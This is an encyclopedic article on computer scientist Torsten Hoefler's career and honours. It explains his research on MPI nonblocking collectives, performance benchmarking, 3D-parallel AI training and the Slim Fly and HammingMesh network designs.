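# Torsten Hoefler: his career and his work on supercomputers, networks and AI systems

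## Career, posts and honours from 2005 to 2026

Torsten Hoefler (born 1981) is a German computer scientist at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich. He directs the university's Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory (SPCL), is Chief Architect for AI and Machine Learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and is a long-term consultant to Microsoft. His field is high-performance computing (HPC), the use of very large computers, made of many machines working on one problem, for science and AI. He works on making these computers fast.

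AI depends on this field because training a large model on a single chip would take far too long, and the largest models do not fit on one. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Much of Hoefler's research concerns that exchange. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, gave him its 2024 Prize in Computing and credited him with having "defined key aspects of the algorithms for distributing AI models" on supercomputers (ACM, 2025). In an interview with Russo (2025), Hoefler estimated that the work behind the prize, which includes many separate methods, had sped up AI training by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He said he had developed most of these methods with other scientists or members of his group.

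### How a supercomputer works

A supercomputer consists of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node has its own processors and memory. In current machines, most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many simple calculations at once. Alps, the main machine at CSCS, has 2,688 nodes, each with four chips that combine a processor and a GPU, according to Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*.

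To use all the nodes at once, a programmer has to divide the problem among them. A weather forecasting program, for example, cuts the atmosphere into patches and gives one to each processor. Wind blows from one patch into the next, so at every time step each processor needs its neighbours' latest values along their shared borders. A processor normally cannot directly read another node's memory, so the processors have to send these values as messages.

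Two quantities set the cost of a message. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message is; bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. As a rough rule,

time = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth).

A link on Alps carries 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second. If the latency is two microseconds, an eight-byte number takes less than a billionth of a second to transmit, so nearly all the delay is latency. A gigabyte takes 40 milliseconds to transmit, which makes the latency negligible. A program that sends many tiny messages can therefore be slow even on a network with very high bandwidth.

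Programmers write these exchanges with the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard set of commands for exchanging data between programs on different nodes. In the simplest case, one process (a running copy of the program) sends data and another receives it, while a collective operation involves a whole group of processes. One collective operation, allreduce, combines numbers from all the processes and gives each of them the result. If four processes hold 3, 5, 1 and 2, an allreduce that adds leaves each of them with 11. In AI training, each accelerator computes from its share of the data how the model's numbers should change, and an allreduce adds up these changes so that every copy of the model is updated in the same way. Hoefler helped to write the parts of the MPI standard that define collective operations.

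### From Chemnitz to Zurich

Hoefler's first degree was a Diplom in computer science, roughly a master's, from Chemnitz University of Technology in eastern Germany. In *Awards*, Hoefler lists the university's best-student prize for 2005 and a German junior researcher award from the same year. He then moved to Indiana University in the United States, the home of Open MPI, a widely used free version of MPI. Andrew Lumsdaine supervised his doctorate there.

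Hoefler's own web pages give different years for the completion of his PhD, but 2008 is better supported than 2007. *Torsten Hoefler's Home Page* gives 2007, while his list of awards has "PhD '08". The biography printed with Russo's interview also gives 2008. *Torsten Hoefler*, his member's entry at Academia Europaea, a European academy of sciences, implies the same year by listing him as a doctoral student at Indiana from 2006 to 2008 and a postdoctoral fellow there from 2008 to 2010.

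From 2010 he worked at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he led performance modelling for the Blue Waters supercomputer. The university's National Center for Supercomputing Applications was preparing the machine with money from the US National Science Foundation. A performance model is a set of formulas for how long each part of a program takes, given the problem size, number of processors and network speed. Engineers fit the formulas to measurements on existing machines and use them to predict how the program will run on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

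ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, calls Blue Waters the "first sustained Petascale supercomputer" in its profile *Professor Torsten Hoefler*. A petascale machine does a million billion calculations per second. Ulmer (2023), writing for CSCS, calls Blue Waters the first petascale supercomputer without the word "sustained", which matters because IBM's Roadrunner had already passed that speed on a standard benchmark in 2008.

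He also taught at Illinois as an adjunct assistant professor. Academia Europaea dates this post from 2010 and Hoefler's home page from 2011, a discrepancy that remains unresolved. He held it by 5 December 2011, when hpc-ch, a website of the Swiss supercomputing community, published *Torsten Hoefler Appointed as Professor at ETH Zurich*. The article describes the new post as a tenure-track assistant professorship of computational science and quotes his blog, where he called the decision between ETH and the German research centre at Jülich "a very hard choice".

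Sources differ on the year Hoefler started at ETH Zurich. He was appointed in 2011. Academia Europaea and Russo list him at ETH from 2012, while his home page lists him there "since 2013". Most plausibly, he was appointed at the end of 2011 and started in 2012. The 2013 date may be related to his adjunct post at Illinois, which Academia Europaea lists as lasting until that year.

The ETH Board, which supervises Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, made Hoefler associate professor of scalable parallel computing on 17 May 2017, according to its *18 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017). The post gave him tenure. The Board promoted him to full professor at its meeting of 23 and 24 September 2020, according to its *11 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2020).

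That second notice also dates his leadership of SPCL to 2012, the year he started in Zurich. The laboratory's motto is "Performance as a Science". In an interview with ACM (2024), Hoefler said that the group builds mathematical models of what an application needs and what a machine can deliver, and studies how to match the two. This research programme is based on the Blue Waters method. It also implies that claims about one program being faster than another should meet the same standards as any other measurement. In IEEE Computer Society's *Hoefler Receives IEEE CS Sidney Fernbach Award* (2022), David Keyes, a computational scientist at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, credited Hoefler with setting the standard for how researchers measure and report performance.

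On 1 September 2023 Hoefler took a second post in Switzerland, as Chief Architect for Machine Learning at CSCS, while keeping his professorship and laboratory. By then he had worked with the centre for years. Ulmer describes him as a link between CSCS and researchers in physics, climate and materials science who needed to adapt their programs to new machines.

### Honours

Most of the honours in the table went to Hoefler personally. The two Gordon Bell prizes went to teams.

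| Award year | Honour | Awarding body | Stated reason | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Latsis Prize | ETH Zurich | Innovative ideas in high-performance computing | Hoefler |
| 2019 | Gordon Bell Prize | ACM | Outstanding achievement in high-performance computing | Team of six |
| 2022 | IEEE Fellow | IEEE, the engineers' association | Contributions to large-scale parallel processing systems and supercomputers | Hoefler |
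| 2022 | Sidney Fernbach Award | IEEE Computer Society | Design of HPC algorithms and systems around the needs of applications; impact on science and industry | Hoefler |
| 2022 | ACM Fellow | ACM | Foundational contributions to HPC and the use of its techniques in machine learning | Hoefler |
| 2023 | Jack Dongarra Early Career Award | ISC High Performance conference | Catalyst for scientific progress | Hoefler, first recipient |
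| 2024 | Max Planck-Humboldt Medal | Max Planck Society and Alexander von Humboldt Foundation | AI in climate research | Hoefler |
| 2024 | ACM Prize in Computing | ACM | Fundamental contributions to HPC and the AI revolution | Hoefler |
| 2025 | Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling | ACM | Innovative parallel computing applied to the climate crisis | Team of 26 |

Award years and announcement years do not always match. IEEE published its 2022 class of fellows in November 2021, and ACM named its 2022 fellows in January 2023. ACM announced the 2024 Prize in Computing on 26 March 2025, so Hoefler lists it under 2025. That prize is for researchers in the early or middle part of their careers and comes with 250,000 US dollars from an endowment by the Indian company Infosys. According to Russo, no scientist working in mainland Europe had won it before. The Fernbach Award comes with 2,000 dollars,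 and its prestige is due to its past winners.

### The two Gordon Bell projects

ACM gives the Gordon Bell Prize each year for using high-performance computing on a real problem in science or engineering. The 2019 project studied heat in transistors. Electrons flowing through a transistor pass some of their energy to the surrounding atoms, which vibrate, and this vibration is heat. The transistors are so small that only quantum mechanics describes this properly. Ziogas, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019) report in *A Data-Centric Approach to Extreme-Scale Ab initio Dissipative Quantum Transport Simulations* that they simulated devices of more than 10,000 atoms. Earlier simulations of this kind had stopped at about 1,000. The team used 4,560 nodes of Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the United States, and reached 85.45 million billion calculations per second.

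Communication was the main thing holding them back. The program has to solve one set of equations for the electrons and another for the vibrations, let the two influence each other, and repeat this 20 to 100 times until the answers settle. In the existing simulator, OMEN, the step that couples the two took 95% of the running time even for a device of about 2,000 atoms, and about 60% of that step was spent on messages between processes. Ziogas and colleagues rewrote the problem with DaCe, a programming system from Hoefler's laboratory that describes the calculation separately from the movement of data, so that an engineer can change how data moves without touching the calculation. The team found a way of dividing the work that makes little sense to a physicist but cuts the data sent by a factor of up to 136. Four of the six authors, including Hoefler, came from SPCL, and the other two, including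 the nanoelectronics specialist Mathieu Luisier, came from ETH's Integrated Systems Laboratory.

The 2025 project simulated the whole Earth system (atmosphere, ocean, land, vegetation and the carbon that moves between them) on a global grid with points 1.25 kilometres apart. At that spacing a model can represent thunderstorms directly, while coarser models have to estimate their effect statistically. The model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing on 20,480 GPUs of JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich, and 91.8 days on 8,192 GPUs of Alps. (The prize announcement in insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2025) gives an older figure of 4,096 GPUs for JUPITER.) These speeds come from runs of three simulated hours and exclude start-up time. The claim in DKRZ's *Hamburg climate scientists receive international award for groundbreaking achievements in high performance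 computing* (2025) that the model is fast enough to simulate a decade in a month is therefore a projection from short runs, though Klocke and colleagues planned a production run of 13 months.

The simulation was fast partly because it used both the GPU and the CPU on each chip. The atmosphere and land ran on the GPUs, while the slower-moving ocean ran on the CPUs, which would otherwise have been mostly idle. The two parts exchanged energy, water and carbon every ten simulated minutes.

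The team also used DaCe on the core of the atmosphere code, which had grown to 2,728 lines of Fortran. More than half of those lines only tuned the program for particular machines. The team removed them, leaving about 1,400 lines of plain calculation, and had DaCe generate a tuned version, which consistently outperformed the one programmers had optimized by hand. Hoefler told Russo (2025) that they chose the core because it uses most of the model's computing power, so improving it has the greatest overall effect.

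The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and the German Climate Computing Center, both in Hamburg, led the climate model project, and six of the 26 prizewinners were from ETH. In the same year, the Gordon Bell committee gave an honourable mention to a ten-member team under Luisier, which also included Hoefler, for a transistor simulation of 42,240 atoms. *A Win for Climate Science* (Giuffreda, 2025) describes both results.

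### Grants from the European Research Council

Hoefler has won four grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research. The first two were a Starting Grant in 2015 and a Consolidator Grant in 2020. According to his home page, both were for data-centric parallel programming, the idea behind DaCe, so these grants led fairly directly to the two Gordon Bell projects.

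He received the other two in 2026. The first, in June, was a Proof of Concept Grant, a smaller ERC award that helps researchers develop the results of an earlier ERC project for practical use. The second, in November, was a Synergy Grant, which funds work on problems that no single research group could solve alone. The European Research Council's *Synergy Grants 2026* (2026) lists 48 grants in that year's round, worth 500 million euros in total.

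## Message passing: letting computers calculate while they communicate

Hoefler's early research was about the time processors waste waiting for messages. Until 2012, every collective operation in the MPI standard was blocking, so a process that called one could do nothing else until it had finished its part of the exchange. In a broadcast, where one process sends a value to all the others, some processes finish their part early and move on. In an allreduce, however, no process can have the result until every process has contributed, so a single late process delays all the others.

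Much of this waiting is avoidable, because network hardware can move data while the processor calculates. For messages between two processes, MPI already had nonblocking commands, which return at once and let the program continue. It had none for collective operations. IBM had added some to its own version of MPI but later dropped them.

Hoefler, his doctoral supervisor Lumsdaine and Wolfgang Rehm of Chemnitz wrote LibNBC, a free library that added the missing nonblocking versions of all of MPI's collective operations. *Implementation and Performance Analysis of Non-Blocking Collective Operations for MPI* (Hoefler, Lumsdaine and Rehm, 2007) describes the library. It uses only commands from MPI-1, the first version of the standard, so it ran on nearly every parallel computer of the time.

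### How LibNBC works

When a program starts an allreduce through LibNBC, the library first writes a schedule of the sends, receives and additions that the process has to perform. It groups these steps into rounds. Steps in the same round can run in parallel, but a round can start only when the previous one is complete.

In the earlier example, four processes hold 3, 5, 1 and 2. In the first round, the first two processes swap numbers and add them, so each gets 8, while the other two do the same and each gets 3. In the second round, each process swaps its subtotal with a process from the other pair, and all four get 11. Every further round doubles the number of processes the operation can cover, so 1,024 processes need ten rounds.

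The call starts the first round and returns a handle that identifies the unfinished operation. The program can now calculate anything that doesn't depend on the result, as long as it leaves the data in transit alone. Meanwhile, the library checks whether the current round is complete and, if so, starts the next. When the program needs the result, it makes a wait call with the handle, which returns only after the last round.

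Suppose a program needs 10 milliseconds for calculation and 4 milliseconds for communication. Done one after the other, they take 14 milliseconds. With perfect overlap they take 10, because all the communication happens during the calculation. If the processor has to spend 1 millisecond managing the exchange, the total is 11. Overlap can save at most the shorter of the two times, so it can halve the running time only if calculation and communication take equally long.

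The gain is often smaller. If the next line of the program needs the sum, the program has no independent work to do and waits as long as before. Programmers may have to reorder their code to find such work.

The rounds can also stall. The portable version of LibNBC could act only when the program called it. If the messages of the first round arrive 1 millisecond into a 10-millisecond calculation, and the program doesn't call the library before the end, the second round starts 9 milliseconds late. To address this, the programmer can insert test calls into the calculation, which let the library start the next round. Each test call takes some processor time, so the programmer has to find a reasonable number. In *Optimizing non-blocking collective operations for InfiniBand*, Hoefler and Lumsdaine (2008) worked on this problem for InfiniBand, a widely used type of supercomputer network. They wanted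 operations to advance without extra work for the processor or the programmer.

### The first experiments

Some MPI experts thought the standard didn't need nonblocking collectives, because a program could run an ordinary blocking operation in a second thread (a strand of the program that runs alongside the main one) while it calculated in the first. In 2007, Hoefler, Kambadur and colleagues compared this approach with LibNBC in *A Case for Standard Non-Blocking Collective Operations*.

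They first timed an all-to-all exchange, in which every process sends different data to every other process. The test ran 128 processes on Coyote, a cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory with two single-core processors per node. When one processor in each node was left free for communication, the thread approach freed nearly all of the main processor's time. When both processors had calculations to do, the thread approach didn't overlap communication with calculation and slowed the program down. LibNBC achieved decent overlap in both cases.

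The second test was a three-dimensional Fourier transform, a calculation common in simulations of molecules and materials. The program transforms a cube of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 points along each of its three directions. Each process holds a stack of flat slices, so it can do the first two directions alone, but the third requires an all-to-all exchange. With LibNBC, a process began sending its first slices as soon as they were ready and kept calculating the rest, so only the sending of the last slices did not overlap with calculation.

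On 128 processes, this improved performance by up to 14.2% on Jaguar, a Cray XT4 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and by 13.7% on Coyote. Jaguar's operating system did not support threads, so the alternative was not available there. These are useful gains, but they come from one calculation at a modest scale, and earlier attempts by other groups to speed up the same transform had given mixed results.

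### Estimating the cost of a message

The rough rule for the time of a message doesn't show how much of that time the processor is busy. For this reason Hoefler, Squyres and colleagues (2006), in *A Case for Non-Blocking Collective Operations*, used LogGP, a cost model that other researchers had published in 1995. Its name lists its five quantities:

- L is the latency, the time a short message spends in the network.
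- o is the overhead, the time a processor is busy sending or receiving one message.
- g is the gap, the minimum time between two messages from the same processor.
- G is the gap per byte, the extra time for each further byte of a long message.
- P is the number of processors.

A message of s bytes then takes

L + 2o + (s − 1)G.

The overhead counts twice because both the sender and the receiver have to handle the message. Only the overhead occupies a processor, so a nonblocking operation lets the processor calculate during the rest of the communication time.

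The formula also gives how long a broadcast takes. With L = 2 microseconds, o = 0.5 microseconds, g = 1 microsecond and G = 0.04 nanoseconds per byte (25 gigabytes per second), an eight-byte number takes about 3 microseconds to reach another process. If one process sends it to 1,023 others in turn, the last message leaves after 1,022 gaps and arrives about 1,025 microseconds after the start.

In a tree broadcast, every process that has the number helps to pass it on. The number of processes that have it doubles in each round, so the broadcast takes about

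⌈log₂ P⌉ × (L + 2o + (s − 1)G),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 processes that is ten rounds, or 30 microseconds. The last process to get the number may wait for all 30, but its processor is busy for only 0.5.

The same tree is slow for large data. A gigabyte takes 40 milliseconds per round, so 400 in total, because each process waits for the whole gigabyte before passing anything on. It is faster to cut the data into pieces and forward each piece while the next is arriving.

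### Hoefler's part in the MPI standard

Hoefler, Kambadur and colleagues wanted these operations in the MPI standard because, they argued, manufacturers tune only what the standard includes and users rely only on that. The MPI Forum, a body of researchers and manufacturers, writes the standard. In February 2008, Hoefler announced a group to work on collective operations for the next major version in *MPI-3 Collectives Workgroup*. Nonblocking collectives were first on the list of topics, and the Forum adopted them with MPI-3.0 in September 2012.

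According to Wikipedia, Hoefler co-wrote two chapters of MPI-2.2, "Collective Communication" and "Process Topologies". Process topologies let a program declare which processes exchange data with each other, so that MPI can place frequent partners close together. According to his own publication list, he was also an author of the same two chapters and of "One-Sided Communications" in the next version, MPI-3.0, which the MPI Forum published in 2012.

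Sources differ on which MPI Forum groups Hoefler chaired. insideHPC's *Torsten Hoefler Wins ACM Prize in Computing* (2025) says he chaired two working groups, one for collective operations and one for process topologies. In a message to the Forum, Hoefler wrote of a single group, "Collective Operations and Topologies". The MPI Forum's *Working Groups*, which lists the committees for individual chapters, names him as chair for topologies but only as one of five members for collective communication. Probably one working group under Hoefler developed both subjects, and separate committees then edited the chapters.

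The operations are still part of the MPI standard. In the current version, 5.0, the MPI Forum's *Nonblocking Collective Operations* still argues that running a blocking operation in a separate thread is often slower. LibNBC became part of Open MPI, and Debian's *coll_libnbc.h* shows that its code is still in version 5.0.8.

### Reading and writing another process's memory

Ordinary message passing requires both sides to take part. In one-sided communication, a process opens a region of its memory to other processes, which can write to it with a "put" command or read from it with a "get". On suitable networks, the hardware accesses this memory directly, so the processor on the other side can go on calculating. Slides by SPCL give the example of a receiver that is running late. Its delay can also hold up the sender in ordinary message passing, but with a put the sender finishes on time.

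The difficulty is knowing when the data is safe to use. A put alone doesn't notify the target process that its memory has changed, and if two processes write to the same place at once, the result may be wrong. Programs therefore need extra commands that mark when accesses begin and end. MPI-2 already had one-sided operations, and MPI-3 extended and redefined them. Hoefler led that work with William Gropp of Illinois and Rajeev Thakur of Argonne National Laboratory. Some of the rules were hard to work out from the standard's English text, so Hoefler, Dinan and colleagues (2015) later restated them as formal logic, which software can use to look for errors in programs.

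It wasn't obvious that the new interface would work on very large machines. If each process kept an eight-byte address for every other process, then on a machine with a million processes, each would need 8 megabytes just to store the addresses. Robert Gerstenberger, Maciej Besta and Hoefler designed methods that need very little memory even with millions of processor cores, and presented them in 2013 in *Enabling Highly-Scalable Remote Memory Access Programming with MPI-3 One Sided*.

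They tested these methods on Blue Waters. A three-dimensional Fourier transform on 65,536 processes ran about twice as fast as with ordinary message passing, and a complete physics application on 524,288 processes ran 13.8% faster. The second figure better indicates what a scientist would gain, because a complete application also spends time on work that faster communication does not affect.

### How far AI libraries resemble MPI

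Most AI training on NVIDIA's GPUs uses the company's own communication library, NCCL. In his 2024 interview with ACM, Hoefler called NCCL and similar libraries "essentially mini-MPI libraries", which take the parts of MPI that AI needs. He added that MPI-3's nonblocking collectives were now "the bread and butter" of communication in AI systems.

The description is accurate for the commands that a programmer uses. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed version 2.19.1 of the library. Hoefler and three NVIDIA engineers are among its authors. As in MPI, a program first defines a group of participants and numbers them from zero. It can then use allreduce, broadcast and three other collective operations, or send data from one GPU to another. An older broadcast command copied the behaviour of MPI's.

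The word "mini" is also fair, because version 2.19.1 offered programmers no one-sided operations and no all-to-all command. Programs had to assemble an all-to-all from individual sends and receives.

The inside of the library is another matter. NCCL began as a tool for GPUs within a single node, while MPI was made for thousands of nodes, as *Optimized Broadcast for Deep Learning Workloads on Dense-GPU InfiniBand Clusters* (2017) explains. NCCL divides each operation among several channels, and each channel runs on a different part of the GPU. It also has three ways of transferring data, which Hu and colleagues compare as follows:

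| Method | What the GPU sends | Share of peak bandwidth | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large blocks; the receiver waits for a whole block | Nearly all | About 6 microseconds |
| LL (low latency) | 4 bytes of data with a 4-byte "ready" flag | 25–50% | About 1 microsecond |
| LL128 | 120 bytes of data with an 8-byte flag | About 95% | About 2 microseconds |

LL128 looks best overall, but it works only on hardware that never splits or reorders a 128-byte write.

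For allreduce, NCCL can arrange the GPUs in a tree or a ring. In a ring of k GPUs, each GPU cuts its data into k segments. Partial sums travel around the ring until each segment is complete, and the finished segments then travel around again until every GPU has all of them. Each GPU makes 2(k − 1) sends of one segment each, so in total it sends less than twice the size of its data, however large the ring is.

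With the LogGP values above, a one-gigabyte allreduce over 1,024 GPUs would take about 86 milliseconds in a ring, of which only 6 come from latency and overhead. An eight-kilobyte allreduce would still take about 6 milliseconds in a ring, but less than 0.1 milliseconds in a tree. Hu and colleagues considered giving such formulas for NCCL but decided against it, because performance depends too much on details such as whether four GPUs are in the same node or in four different ones.

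NCCL also uses a separate CPU thread to manage network traffic, an approach similar to the one that performed worse than LibNBC in 2007. On Coyote, such a thread took up half of a node's calculating power. In an AI system the GPUs do most of the calculating, so a CPU thread takes up little of the system's calculating power. Some of the overhead has moved to the GPU, where NCCL's channels occupy units that could otherwise work on the model.

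Hoefler's comparison is therefore right about the operations but much less so about how they are implemented. It also doesn't show that NCCL's designers took nonblocking operation from MPI-3. Programs already gave GPUs work by placing it in a queue and carrying on, so a GPU library would probably have worked this way without MPI-3.

### Rules for measuring performance

All of these results depend on fair measurement, and Hoefler came to think that his field was careless about it. In *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (2015), Hoefler and Belli sampled 120 papers from three leading conferences. They found that readers often could not tell whether a reported improvement was real or due to chance, and proposed twelve rules for benchmarking.

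The first rule concerns speedup, the number of times faster a program runs on many processors than on one. If a program takes 1,000 seconds on one processor and 20 seconds on 100, its speedup is 50. But if a well-written program for a single processor takes only 100 seconds to do the same work, the speedup over that program is five. The rule therefore requires authors to say what they used as the base case for comparison and how fast it ran. According to slides that Hoefler presented in 2019, 39 of the papers reported speedups, and 15 of those did not give the performance of the base case.

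Another rule deals with averages. If a computer does 100 billion calculations at 10 billion per second and another 100 billion at 50 billion per second, the average of the two speeds is 30 billion per second. But the work takes 12 seconds in total, so the overall speed is under 17 billion per second. Under other rules, authors should show how much their measurements vary from run to run and, where possible, compare a result with the machine's theoretical best. Hoefler's own 2007 paper on nonblocking collectives would not have met all of these rules. It plots running times in seconds, as the first rule requires, but gives its gains as "up to" a percentage, with no measure of variation.

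Some of this advice was old. David Bailey, an American computational scientist, had mocked the same habits in "Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses", and his *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) added real examples and guidelines. Hoefler and Belli added a count of how often the problems occurred and a more thorough treatment of the statistics. *Benchmarking data science* (Hoefler, 2022) used Bailey's humorous format to list twelve ways to mislead readers about the speed of data science programs, each with advice on how to avoid it.

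## Splitting AI training across chips and designing networks for it

The data that an AI training run sends over the network depends on how its developers divide the work. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (Ben-Nun and Hoefler, 2018) surveyed 240 papers on the subject and described the main methods in one framework. ACM calls it Hoefler's most cited paper.

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, using a large set of numbers called parameters. In every training step, the computer runs a batch of examples forward through the layers, measures the error, and works backward to find how each parameter should change. These changes are the gradients. Developers can split this work in three ways:

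- Data parallelism splits the batch among accelerators that each hold the whole model. An allreduce adds up their gradients, so the amount of data to send depends on the size of the model.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of consecutive layers. Each accelerator passes its outputs to the one that holds the next layers, and the errors travel back the same way. This takes little communication, but the last accelerators have nothing to do at the start of a step.
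- Operator parallelism splits the individual layers. Each accelerator computes part of a layer's output, and the accelerators have to combine their parts before they can go on. The survey calls this model parallelism.

The largest models need more than one of these forms of parallelism. According to *DeepSpeed*, a Microsoft blog post about its training software, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes during training, while NVIDIA's A100 GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. Data parallelism alone can't train a model that large, because every accelerator would still need to hold all of it, so 3D parallelism combines all three forms.

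### An example with 4,096 accelerators

Suppose a developer trains GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, on 4,096 accelerators arranged as 8 × 16 × 32. Eight accelerators share each layer. Sixteen such groups, with six layers each, form a pipeline that holds one copy of the model, so each accelerator stores 1/128 of the parameters, about 1.4 billion. The full system holds 32 copies.

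If a batch has 1,536 text samples, each copy processes 48 of them. Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022), in *HammingMesh*, put the output of one GPT-3 layer at about 100 megabytes per sample, with four bytes per number. The operator split they assume needs four allreduces of that size per layer and sample. For each accelerator, one training step then involves roughly the following:

| Split | Ways | What the accelerators exchange | Operations per step | Data per step |
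|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 8 | Partial results within a layer | 1,152 | 115 gigabytes |
| Pipeline | 16 | Layer outputs and errors | 96 | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Data | 32 | Gradients | 1 | 5.5 gigabytes |

The operator split needs by far the fastest links, so Microsoft's engineers kept it inside a node where they could. Megatron-Turing NLG, a later model with 530 billion parameters, followed the same plan. Each copy of the model used 280 GPUs, with an eight-way operator split inside a node and a 35-way pipeline across nodes, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

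The table doesn't show the time that groups spend idle in the pipeline. If the 48 samples enter one at a time, the last group waits 15 turns for its first sample, and every group works for only 48 of 63 turns, or 76% of the time. More samples per copy would raise that percentage, but training suffers if the batch becomes too large.

Each accelerator can have an address of three numbers, one for each split. It exchanges data only with accelerators that share two of its three numbers. If the accelerators pass data around rings, each communicates directly with at most six of the other 4,095. This pattern is a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each line of accelerators closes into a ring.

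### Who named 3D parallelism

Hoefler told ACM that he and others coined the term "3D parallelism" within Microsoft, based on the survey. He also said the survey was among the first works to bring the three methods into a single view. Ben-Nun and Hoefler describe an earlier system, Google's DistBelief, that combined all three, and they call such combinations "hybrid parallelism".

The published record fits his account of the name, but it doesn't show who at Microsoft first used it or whether the DeepSpeed team got it from him. On 3 January 2020, Microsoft filed a patent application, later granted as *Distributed processing architecture* (Hoefler, Heddes and colleagues, 2023), for a computer that supports combinations of data, pipeline and layer parallelism. The name isn't in the patent's abstract but does appear in the DeepSpeed post, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI tool enables ‘extremely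 large’ models with a trillion parameters* (2020) dates that release to 10 September 2020. So Hoefler was working on the idea at Microsoft at least eight months before the company used the name in public.

### Slim Fly: any two switches within two hops

Hoefler was already designing networks before the survey. Large clusters usually use a fat tree, in which servers connect to a bottom level of switches and higher levels connect those switches. In a nonblocking fat tree, every level has enough links for all servers to send at full speed. This works well for any traffic but needs many switches and cables.

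Besta and Hoefler (2019), in *Slim Fly*, an extended version of a 2014 conference paper, started from a question in mathematics: how many switches can a network have if each has a fixed number of links and no two are more than two hops apart? With seven links per switch, a switch has seven neighbours, and each of these has six other links. The network can therefore have at most

1 + 7 + 7 × 6 = 50

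switches. It reaches 50 only if no two of these routes lead to the same switch, and mathematicians have known a network that achieves this since 1960. Slim Fly uses it as a small case and comes close to the limit at larger sizes. With 25 links per switch, the limit is 626 switches and Slim Fly has 578.

If each of those 578 switches also connects to 13 servers, the network holds about 7,500 servers and each switch needs 38 ports. A nonblocking fat tree for the same number of servers, built from 38-port switches, needs three levels and about 990 switches. Besta and Hoefler found that their design improved on older ones in latency, bandwidth, resilience, cost and power use.

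A weakness of the design is that only one route of at most two hops joins each pair of switches in the 50-switch network. If all the servers on one switch send to servers on another, they compete for the same link while other links go unused. The network then has to send some of the traffic by longer routes, so its performance depends heavily on good routing.

*A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) reports on the first real Slim Fly installation, a test cluster with 200 servers. The team developed a routing method for it on InfiniBand and tested the cluster on AI training, graph analysis and linear algebra. They concluded that Slim Fly performs at least as well as a nonblocking fat tree and costs less at large sizes.

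Slim Fly's cost advantage has to be projected because it doesn't appear at 200 servers. With 36-port switches, a fat tree for 200 servers needs only 18 switches, while a Slim Fly with four servers per switch needs 50. Slim Fly becomes cheaper once the network is large enough that a fat tree needs a third level of switches.

### HammingMesh: cheap boards joined by rows and columns

Slim Fly is a general-purpose network in which any server can send to any other at high speed, but 3D-parallel training doesn't need that. Suppose each of the 4,096 accelerators in the example has one link of 50 gigabytes per second. A nonblocking fat tree can carry 102.4 terabytes per second between two halves of the machine. If the 32-way rings are cut in half, the 256 links between the halves can carry 12.8 terabytes per second. The training pattern therefore needs only an eighth of the capacity the fat tree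 provides.

HammingMesh provides less bandwidth across the machine and more between neighbours. Hoefler developed much of the idea during a sabbatical at Microsoft, and the ten authors of the paper include five others from the company. It works as follows:

1. Each accelerator has links in four directions: north, east, south and west. It can pass on packets meant for others, so it also acts as a small switch.
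2. Short metal traces on a circuit board join neighbouring accelerators into a grid, for example of 4 × 4. These are much cheaper than cables.
3. The links at the edges of the board lead to switches. One set of switches joins all boards in the same row, and another joins all boards in the same column.
4. A packet for a board in another row and column first travels along its row to a board in the right column, and then along that column.

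The paper's example accelerator has four such sets of links, each forming a separate network, or plane. HammingMesh can connect 1,024 accelerators with an 8 × 8 arrangement of 4 × 4 boards. Each board has eight links in total at its east and west edges, so a row of eight boards exactly fills a 64-port switch. The eight rows and eight columns need 16 switches per plane, or 64 in total. A nonblocking fat tree with the same number of links per accelerator needs 768 switches.

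The 4,096-accelerator example also fits well on a 16 × 16 arrangement of boards, with each copy of the model taking up a block of 2 × 4 boards. The eight-way operator rings run across two boards and the 16-way pipelines across four. Only the gradients, which the accelerators exchange once per step, have to travel between blocks.

Hoefler and colleagues compared the designs in simulations of more than 120 billion packets. For about 16,000 accelerators, they found:

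| Network | Cost (million dollars) | All-to-all bandwidth | Allreduce bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonblocking fat tree | 680 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Fat tree with upper levels cut by 75% | 271 | 24.0% | 99.8% |
| Dragonfly (closely linked groups of switches) | 429 | 71.5% | 98.6% |
| HammingMesh, 2 × 2 boards | 224 | 25.0% | 92.3% |
| HammingMesh, 4 × 4 boards | 43.3 | 10.5% | 92.2% |
| Two-dimensional torus | 39.5 | 1.1% | 91.4% |

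All-to-all bandwidth is a share of what the accelerators can send, and allreduce bandwidth is a share of the theoretical maximum. The costs cover switches and cables at April 2022 prices. They leave out the circuit boards and the accelerators' own ports, which favours HammingMesh because it moves some of the network's work onto those parts.

Most of the saving comes from large boards. With 2 × 2 boards, HammingMesh costs only slightly less than the reduced fat tree and has about the same all-to-all bandwidth. With 4 × 4 boards, a single 64-port switch can connect a whole line of accelerators across 32 boards, so the network doesn't need a tree of switches. Allreduce bandwidth then costs 14.5 times less than in a nonblocking fat tree.

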